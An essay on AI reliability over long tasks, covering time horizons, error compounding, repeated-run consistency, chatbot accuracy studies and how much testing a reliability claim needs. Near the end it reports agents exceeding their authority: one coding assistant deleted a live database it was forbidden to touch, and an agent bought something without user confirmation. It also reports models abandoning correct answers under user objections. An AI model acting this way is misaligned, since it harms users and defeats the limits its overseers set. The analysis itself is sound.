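Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to its score but lets it complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. Such tests may also fail to distinguish a 99% model from a 99.9% model, since faulty questions alone can lower a model's score by a few points.

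The formula also shows how scores on a puzzle can collapse as the puzzle grows. A model that makes 99% of its moves correctly would solve the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with five disks (31 moves) but only 8% of the time with eight (255 moves). Sinha and colleagues interpret the Apple results as failures to carry out a plan rather than failures to reason. Execution errors can't fully explain the failures on every long problem, because Petty and colleagues saw models abandon a sound method as the problems grew.

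### What the formula leaves out

Real tasks can break each of the formula's assumptions. For example, if a model errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of its own errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

When independent steps differ in difficulty, using their average accuracy always overestimates the chance of completing the task. For example, if 99 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 50% of the time, the average accuracy is 99.4%. Raising that average to the 100th power gives a 55% chance of success, but the true chance is 45%.

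Errors may also cluster in particular runs. If a model makes no errors in 90% of runs and gets 10% of the steps wrong in the rest, its average error rate is 1%. But it completes at least 90% of its 100-step tasks, compared with about 37% if errors were independent.

Finally, one error can make the next more likely. This matters in tasks where a few mistakes are acceptable, because a model that makes one may keep making more. It doesn't affect the chance of a flawless run, which depends only on whether a first error occurs.

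### Failure rates per minute of human work

Most work doesn't divide into equal steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it should succeed four times in five. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so neither horizon is the time an agent spends working. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

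Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Its 50% horizon h would then be a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and its chance of completing a task of length t would be

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is pⁿ again, with n counting minutes instead of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of completing it, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of it.

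Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

People fit the formula much less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them about a 0.4% chance at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. (Ord incorrectly gives this prediction as 6.25%.) They actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but notes that mixing the results of more and less able people could also produce a slow decline.

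### Why is the 80% horizon so short?

The models' results also began to differ from the formula's predictions. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), already reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate predicts about three times shorter. Claude Opus 4.5 later had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original task suite. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes.

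Differences between tasks could produce this gap even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose that, at every length, 30% of tasks suit the agent badly and have a half-life of 20 minutes, while the other 70% have a half-life of 10 hours. The agent's overall success rate is

0.3 × 2^(−t/20) + 0.7 × 2^(−t/600)

with t in minutes. This comes to 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, matching METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5. The agent fails many fairly short tasks because they are the wrong kind, then declines slowly on the rest.

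In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every attempt at another third. These tasks were around GPT-5's 50% horizon at the time, but that horizon was a poor guide to its chances on any one task. Someone with a two-hour job would learn more by trying the model on several similar jobs than from the average.

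Ord had pointed out in a footnote that mixing tasks in this way distorts the curve. In February 2026, however, he withdrew the claim that the failure rate is constant, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent's risk of failure probably falls as it gets further into a task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the horizon curve can't support that conclusion. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as with Claude Opus 4.5, different mixes of tasks can produce exactly the same curve whether the risk of failure within each task rises, falls or stays constant.

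Repeating each task can help show whether an agent's failure rate is constant or rises as the task goes on. If the rate is constant, the agent is as likely to succeed twice at a 30-minute task as once at a 60-minute task with the same half-life. If the rate rises, two successes at 30 minutes are more likely, because neither attempt reaches the riskier second half-hour.

Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five most capable models in the original suite, the results pointed to a rising risk. The newer suite gave a similar result for nine of ten leading models, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

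These results depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, such as that repeated runs fail independently. They also treat a one-hour task as if it were the first hour of a two-hour task. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, so an apparent rise in risk could just mean that as tasks take people longer, their difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord's first essay, drops the idea of accumulating risk and treats a task's length more like an opponent's rating in chess. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of h succeeds at a task of length t with probability h/(h + t), so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. This version fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet very well and Claude Opus 4.5 badly. Checking the work at intervals should help a lot if long tasks fail because small risks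 accumulate. If they fail because they contain something the agent can't do, checks will reveal the failure but may not prevent it.

### How long a task can an agent do 99% of the time?

The choice of curve matters most to users who need high reliability. METR's curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how steeply success falls. Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.58, and the curve then puts its 99% horizon at about 7 seconds. A constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon puts it at about 4 minutes. Neither number is a measurement. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

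The longest horizons are also uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger task suite, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's estimated 50% horizon by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%, so figures from the two suites aren't comparable. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the results give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate drops to half. METR's page lists no horizon for the newer Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

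### Adding small numbers, thousands of times

To study long tasks without these differences in difficulty, Sinha and colleagues used a very simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. The model receives one word per turn, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −30, the total after those two words is −18. The model doesn't have to plan anything or recall any facts.

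All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

The first step is easier than the others because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. Near-perfect accuracy on that step therefore overstates how accurately the model does an ordinary step. But accuracy also kept falling over later turns.

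To find out why, the researchers rewrote the first 99 turns of the conversation so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then checked whether the model updated the total correctly on turn 100. When the history had no errors, smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone hurt them, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But even these large models became less accurate as the researchers added errors to the history.

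Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A model learns in training to continue text in the way that best fits what came before, and a history full of mistakes may make another mistake a better fit. The effect can explain why a run gets worse after it first goes wrong, but not why it first goes wrong.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

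The researchers then gave reasoning models many words at once and searched for the largest number they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column converts each result into the constant error rate that would produce it under pⁿ:

| Model | Longest sum at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
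| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, managed no more than six. The error rates are only equivalents, because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one at a time. The four models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may handle longer tasks. A high score also doesn't guarantee good performance on real work, where an agent must choose among many possible actions. But a model that loses track of a sum after a few hundred additions would be risky for work that requires hundreds of exact updates without a tool to do them.

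### Errors planted in a solution

Whether one mistake ruins a task depends on whether the model notices it. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested this by giving 13 models the beginning of a worked solution to a grade-school problem and asking them to finish it. Each model saw correct and altered versions of 100 solutions for each type of change. These are the percentages of problems solved when the change was a false calculation:

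| Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with a false calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |

The average drop across all 13 models was 18 points, but most of that came from the smaller models. One solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 without comment and answered 27 instead of 28. When another solution gave 40 − 7 as 89, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the mistake, recalculated and got the right answer.

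Other changes lowered scores less. Adding irrelevant steps lowered them by less than half a point on average, and leaving out steps lowered them by about two. Changing units partway through, such as from minutes to seconds, lowered them by about nine points, but many of the problems didn't specify a unit for the answer, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been acceptable.

The strong models' results suggest that the no-repair assumption in pⁿ is too pessimistic for them on easy arithmetic. However, many of the planted errors were blatant, such as 9 × 4 = 15. A model's own mistakes are likely to be more plausible, and whatever caused the model to make one might also stop it from noticing. Short problems are also easy to check because the whole solution fits in a few lines, whereas an agent may discover an early mistake only after hours of work that depends on it.

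### A million steps without an error

Another way to complete a long task despite small error rates is to catch each error before the next step begins. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering and made roughly one error per thousand steps when its answers were short. At that rate, the chance of finishing without an error, pⁿ, would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ without such checks.

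Their system asked the model for each move in a separate request. Each request contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every alternative, which would make a wrong choice extremely rare if errors were independent. It then used the accepted position in the next request.

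It also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, instead of trying to fix them. Long answers were often a sign of confusion, and about 10% of them were wrong. More importantly, their errors tended to occur on the same steps. The first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and discarding these answers made this less common.

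The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps needed only the minimum number of votes, but one took 18 rounds for no obvious reason. If the model had usually given the same wrong answer on even one step, the vote would have selected that answer and the whole solution would have failed.

Separate requests also prevent self-conditioning, because the model's earlier mistakes are never in its input. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same arrangement as a baseline on this puzzle for a similar reason. But a request that includes only the current position can't show that an earlier move was wrong, so the system has to catch every error at the step where it occurs.

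The method works because each step of this puzzle has one correct answer that depends on very little information. With the standard strategy, a player alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction and making the only legal move with another disk. The position and the previous move therefore determine the next move. Correct answers to the same step are identical, so a program can count votes by looking for exact matches.

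Meyerson and colleagues gave the models a strategy, and they distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers when models also divide up the task, but acknowledge that some important problems may not break down into small enough steps.

METR's typical example of a long task is much less tidy. It involves debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. A programmer can't reduce that history to a list of disk positions. Two good repairs may also have almost no code in common, so a system that counts identical answers would treat them as disagreeing.

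## How consistent are models on real work?

Even on messy work such as debugging, a tester can give an agent the same job several times and record whether it finishes. Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of tau-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files or short programs. They are meant to be simple for people, who typically get over 90% right. In the airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and changes them under the airline's rules. The agent passes if the final database matches the intended one. Dropping the faulty airline tasks left 26.

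According to the paper, each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the data format to measure how much each change reduced accuracy.

### A score for repeated runs

Let p be the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. The researchers score the task as

(2p − 1)²

and average the scores over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, and so does a task that it never solves. A task that it solves half the time scores 0.

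Suppose agent X succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while agent Y always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The table also gives pass@5, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds, and pass^5, the chance that all five do:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |

Agent X suits a job where someone can check the result and try again. Agent Y is easier to manage for issuing refunds, where the first attempt counts, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

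A small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. If an agent succeeds half the time, its true score is 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so its measured score averages 0.2. Agent X would average about 0.49 over five runs instead of 0.36. This doesn't matter much for comparing models that had the same number of runs, but it does mean that the published scores are somewhat flattering. (The conference version of the paper also corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated this measure, so older figures may differ.)

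### Small gains in two years

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The study's public dashboard has a page for each model. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give these results for the customer-service tasks:

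| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

These figures apparently come from three runs per task, not five. A task would then score 1 if all three outcomes agree and 1/9 if they split two to one, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.829 means that 5 of the 26 tasks split. The accuracy and consistency figures for all three models fit three runs to the last digit, and none fit five.

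That makes it possible to work out roughly how many tasks each model solved every time:

| Model | Solved in all three runs | Mixed results | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |

Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, is nearly as consistent as GPT-5.5, but mostly because it fails the same tasks every time. Their difference in consistency comes from two tasks, far too few to show a trend. GPT-5.5 consistently succeeds at most of the tasks that Claude 3 Haiku consistently fails. An airline would care a great deal about that improvement, but outcome consistency is designed not to measure it.

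The way the overall score is calculated also makes progress look slow. It averages consistency, robustness (how much accuracy survives the changes) and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results). Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.98 for robustness, so no later model could improve much on that third of the total. Consistency covers outcomes, but also whether an agent takes similar actions in a similar order and at a similar cost. The agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, which lowers the score even when every run succeeds. A customer probably wouldn't notice the varied order, though an auditor might want it fixed.

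The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy results partly from how the researchers built the score. The more basic finding, that outcomes vary between runs of the same task, is better supported. GPT-5.5 succeeded on some runs and failed on others for about a fifth of the customer-service tasks, and any two of its runs on the same task had different outcomes about 13% of the time.

GAIA is harder to interpret because its agents search the live web. If a page changes or loads slowly, two runs of the same task take place under different conditions, so some of the variation may come from the websites. Each benchmark also used only one scaffold (the software that lets a model call tools and see their output), and a different scaffold could give different results. The researchers plan to test coding products such as Claude Code and Codex, which many people use for this kind of work.

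### Rewording and broken tools

Rabanser and colleagues report that models handled technical faults well, but many still lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded. They call this counterintuitive. It is also surprising because plain paraphrases barely affected strong models in the earlier tests.

The way the instructions were reworded explains part of this. GPT-4o rewrote each one in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rewritten version reads "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". Typos lowered even strong models' scores in the tests by Romanou and colleagues, so they may be partly responsible here. The rewrites also vary in difficulty. Another version of the same question mentions both France and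 Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital.

The effect also depended on the type of task. Rewording the customer-service tasks hardly reduced most leading models' performance, and it didn't reduce GPT-5.5's at all. On GAIA, the same style of rewording sharply reduced several models' performance. The researchers suggest that a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so an agent that slightly misreads a request often still picks the right one. An agent that misreads a research question may start with the wrong search and build on whatever it finds.

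The test of technical faults was milder than it sounds. The researchers set faults such as timeouts and server errors to strike 20% of tool calls. But in the pseudocode they published, the software then retries the call up to three times before the agent sees any error, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail with probability

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105

so the agent would see an error on only about 2% of calls. An agent that made ten calls would have about a 19% chance of seeing one at all, and it could then simply try again. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, near-perfect scores say little about how agents cope when a service is down for an hour.

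The researchers changed the data format by renaming fields, for example from "flight_number" to "flightNumber", and rewriting times such as 14:00 as 2:00 PM. GPT-5.5 kept about 92% of its original accuracy after these changes, a larger drop than changes in wording caused. With so few tasks, that difference is about five runs, and chance could account for it.

### Confidence and broken rules

Unpredictable failures would be less of a problem if the agent could detect them. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. Newer models, and Claude models in particular, gave ratings closer to their actual success rates.

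Confidence ratings can be accurate on average without showing which tasks failed. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly accurate on average, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check. The researchers also measured how often an agent gave a higher rating to a task it had solved than to one it had failed, where guessing would give 50%. On the customer-service tasks, GPT-5.5 reached 72%, GPT-5.2 reached 57% and Claude 3 Haiku reached 41%. On GAIA, this ability had not noticeably improved, and it had become worse in some of the most recent models.

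The newer models also broke fewer of the airline's rules. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of runs and Claude 3 Haiku in about 64%. The most common violation across models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. These errors might come from faulty arithmetic or a misread policy, and the violation count doesn't distinguish between them.

One weakness of this part of the study is that GPT-4o judged the violations, although it is much older than the models being tested. The researchers list human checks of its verdicts as future work. GPT-4o also rated how serious each violation was. The paper describes most of them as low to moderate, but GPT-5.5's average on the dashboard falls between medium and high. That average covers only about five runs, so a single serious case could have produced it.

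### Seven hundred claims, ten times each

People who use a chatbot for advice usually ask once, so they don't see whether its answer would change. HealthDay (2026) describes a study in which Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge whether each of more than 700 scientific claims was true or false in light of earlier research. They asked about each claim ten times in identical words. For several claims, ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

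Those claims would score 0 on the outcome measure above. But "several" out of more than 700 is a small share, and an even split is the most extreme form of inconsistency. The number of claims on which ChatGPT changed its answer at least once would be more informative.

ChatGPT was right about 80% of the time. The headline figure is a lower one, 60%, which the researchers got by correcting for guesses. The sum is the one Jiang and Zhai used to correct agreement for chance, with 50% as the chance level:

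(0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

ChatGPT answered 80% correctly, so HealthDay is wrong to call its result a "D", which a school would give for 60%. HealthDay's other description, "60% better than random guessing", is also wrong. The correction for guessing also assumes that guesses would be right half the time, which may not hold if most of the claims were true and the model tended to call them true.

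The study allowed only two answers, "true" and "false". Research on many claims is mixed, and a model that puts the chance of a claim being true near 50% will flip between the two at random. For some claims, "the evidence is mixed" would have been a better answer, and it might have been stable. Still, a person who gets a confident "true" has no way to know that the next person to ask may get the opposite answer.

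The news report doesn't name the version of ChatGPT, so the results can't show how a current model would do.

### The same questions every day

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact in October 2026, describes a longer test of finished products. Staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers scored the answers by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, an account of the results by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

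Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model failed to give a coherent answer. Five chatbots answering 22 questions a day for ten weeks would produce about 7,700 answers, so the striking examples were drawn from a large number of answers.

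In one of these examples, chatbots were asked when England last won a major football trophy. The right answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. TRT Haber reports that several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The right answer didn't change between those days, so the chatbots were inconsistent.

This variation isn't necessarily random, though. A chatbot is a model plus whatever the company has built around it, often including web search. The company may update the model overnight, or the search may return different pages. To separate these causes from ordinary variation between runs, a tester would have to ask each question several times on the same day.

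Other questions have answers that change over time, and for these consistency is the wrong goal. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, but on 15 September DeepSeek still named Starmer. A chatbot that named Starmer all summer would have been consistent but wrong for weeks. Some chatbots also gave an asylum support rate of £8.86 a week, which £9.95 had replaced in June 2025.

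An error about small boats is closer to the reasoning failures in earlier sections. Most chatbots gave correct figures when asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, but on 4 August Gemini gave 12,210. It had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is right, but the result still includes anyone who arrived on 1 August. Gemini had all the numbers it needed but did not account for the unstated condition that the two periods must end on the same day.

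Full Fact had begun a separate trial in February 2026. Its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims circulating online, both just before publishing a fact check and afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, such as accepting AI-generated pictures as real. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing the new fact check. A test that scored models on repeating the same answer would count those corrections as failures.

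### Other languages and a user who disagrees

Scientists at University College London and UNESCO tested 33 models on questions about climate change in English and 12 other languages. According to the Russian news report *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), the same model gave different answers in different languages to almost half of the questions.

That may be less serious than it sounds, because a question asked in 13 languages has many chances to produce one odd answer. If each version had an independent 5% chance of departing from the model's usual answer, about 49% of questions would show a difference. The fall in accuracy is a better guide to the harm. Accuracy fell by a few percentage points for some models and 10 to 16 for others, depending on the language, so speakers of the worse-served languages get a less accurate product.

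The researchers also tested whether it mattered who was asking. They had 15 models assess common misconceptions, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Introducing the user as a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a sceptic did not change the models' accuracy. After several rounds of objections, however, accuracy had fallen by 30–35%, and all 15 models gave way noticeably more often. The first objection, which amounted to "I don't think that's right", was usually enough to make a model give way.

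This weakness differs from run-to-run variation because the conversation has changed. But an objection without evidence is no reason to change a correct answer. Golsefid's conflicting instructions had a similar effect. People are most likely to object when they already hold the misconception, so the model becomes less accurate for those who most need the correction.

Models judged the effect of a single climate policy correctly in 72% to 89% of cases, but did no better than guessing on combinations of two. If the two policies push in opposite directions, the answer depends on which effect is larger, and a model can't work that out from the direction of each. The poor results on combinations therefore don't necessarily show that models fail to put two known facts together.

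### Wrong answers and misled users

Two other large tests measured only accuracy, so they can't show whether a chatbot would repeat an answer, but they do show how much accuracy varies by product. In October 2026, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put American voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Claude was wrong or out of date on about one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten.

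Anthropic objected that some of the testing went through the programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared the interface with the website and found similar results.

The Open Data Institute ran a similar test on British public services with more than 22,000 prompts. Many answers were correct, but Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that quality varied a lot, especially on specialised questions, and that the chatbots rarely indicated when they lacked the information to answer. One model gave the false answer that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could lead someone to spend money on an unnecessary court case.

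The institute also found that long replies buried the key facts, so a person can come away with the wrong idea even when the model's answer contains the right one. Users can also leave out important details. A person with a sudden, severe headache who types only "bad headache" may get advice for an ordinary headache, which is a reasonable response to that description. A model that identifies a condition from a complete written case may therefore be much less helpful to a patient who doesn't know which symptoms to mention.

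This failure comes from the model and the user together, not from contradictory answers or broken rules of logic. A more consistent model would make the same fact easy to miss every time. Tests of the model alone would miss such failures, so a tester has to watch people use the model and check what they decide afterwards. The product may need to ask more questions or give shorter answers, even if the underlying model reasons well.

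The opposite problem is that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), cited by Computer Weekly, this happens because they overlook signs of an error or assume that the system's judgement is better than their own.

### What incident reports can show

Rabanser and colleagues collect several cases of chatbots failing in real use. A customer asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it told him that he could apply for a refund within 90 days, even after flying. He bought a full-fare ticket to a funeral, but the airline refused the refund because its actual policy didn't allow one. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and ordered the airline to pay damages. In New York, a city government chatbot gave businesses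 advice that would have led them to break the law.

Such reports show that a kind of harm is possible. They also reveal consequences that a benchmark can't, such as who had to pay. But they don't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the conversations that went well. An error rate of one in a hundred could produce the same headline as one in ten million. A widely used product can also get more headlines than a rarely used one that fails more often.

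They usually don't identify the cause either. The Air Canada chatbot might have drawn a bad inference from the right policy, found an old page or invented the rule. Without the system's records or a way to repeat the question, an outsider can't tell which. The chatbot may even have been consistent and given every customer the same wrong answer, which would have been worse.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have exposed the New York chatbot's weakness before its release, and also the weaknesses behind two incidents with agents. This is plausible but untested, because they matched each incident to a suitable measure after the fact and did not run the measures on the systems involved.

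The two agent incidents also involve acting without permission. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user confirmation it was supposed to get. An agent can make this kind of mistake even when its reasoning is sound, for example by correctly working out how to delete a database it isn't allowed to delete. It can also get a refund wrong while following every rule.

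Faulty reasoning and exceeding authority call for different remedies. Better arithmetic won't stop an agent from exceeding its authority. A block on deleting live data works however badly the agent reasons. But an agent might also delete a database because it misread the instruction or lost track of which copy it was working on, and then faulty reasoning would be part of the cause. Testing for this would require giving the agent the same job many times on a disposable copy of the database, and recording how often it deleted anything and whether it had correctly restated the prohibition beforehand.

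## How much testing does a reliability claim need?

Suppose a tester gives an agent the same job 100 times on a disposable copy of a database, and the agent never deletes anything it shouldn't. An agent that makes this mistake once in 200 jobs on average would still complete 100 jobs without making it about 61% of the time. A test with no failures rules out only failure rates high enough that at least one failure would probably have occurred.

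### The rule of three

As with the steps of a long task, n independent trials that each fail with probability f all succeed with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. By the usual standard, a tester rejects any failure rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

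f ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound, not an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower. For small n the approximation is poor, so the first row of this table uses the exact solution:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
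| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The five models that got the car wash question right in all ten of Opper's runs are in the first row.

Most safety benchmarks are too small to support claims about rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would give no harmful responses on a 313-prompt benchmark 73% of the time. With 2,100 prompts, the largest set in that review, this would happen about 12% of the time.

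A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a claim of "below 0.1%" would then need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. The tester should choose the number of trials in advance, because continuing after a failure and stopping as soon as the results look good produces a bound that is too low.

### A thousand questions that count as fewer

The replication of Apple's irrelevant-clause test used 1,000 questions, made up of ten versions of each of 100 templates. A model may get all ten versions right or all ten wrong, depending on whether it reads the template correctly. In that extreme case, the test gives no more information than 100 questions would.

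*GYROval* gives a standard formula for the cases in between. If each template has m versions, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, the tester divides the number of questions by

1 + ρ(m − 1)

With ρ = 0.5 and m = 10, the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is 5.5, so 1,000 questions give about as much information as 182 independent ones. If the model got them all right, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.6%, not 0.3%. But a test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ. A cautious tester would count only the 100 templates and claim a failure rate below 3%.

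When there are some failures, a tester can correct the margin of error by resampling whole templates, as the replicators did. A program draws 100 templates at random, allowing repeats, keeps each template's ten results together and calculates the average accuracy. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the 95% confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, automates this, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the same purpose.

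The correction can be large. Suppose a model scores 90% because it fails every version of ten templates. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a margin of error of about two points, while resampling templates gives about six. With only a few templates, even the corrected interval can be too narrow. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for formulas of this kind, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the standard formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

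### Testing what people will actually ask

Even 3,000 independent questions can mislead if they are the wrong questions. Suppose a model fails 20% of one kind of request and never fails on anything else. If that kind makes up 1% of the test but 30% of actual use, the failure rates are

test: 0.01 × 20% = 0.2%

actual use: 0.30 × 20% = 6%

The test understates the problem by a factor of 30, and a small test could miss it. A 300-question test would include three requests of this kind, and the model would get all three right about half the time. In those cases, the tester would claim a failure rate below 1%.

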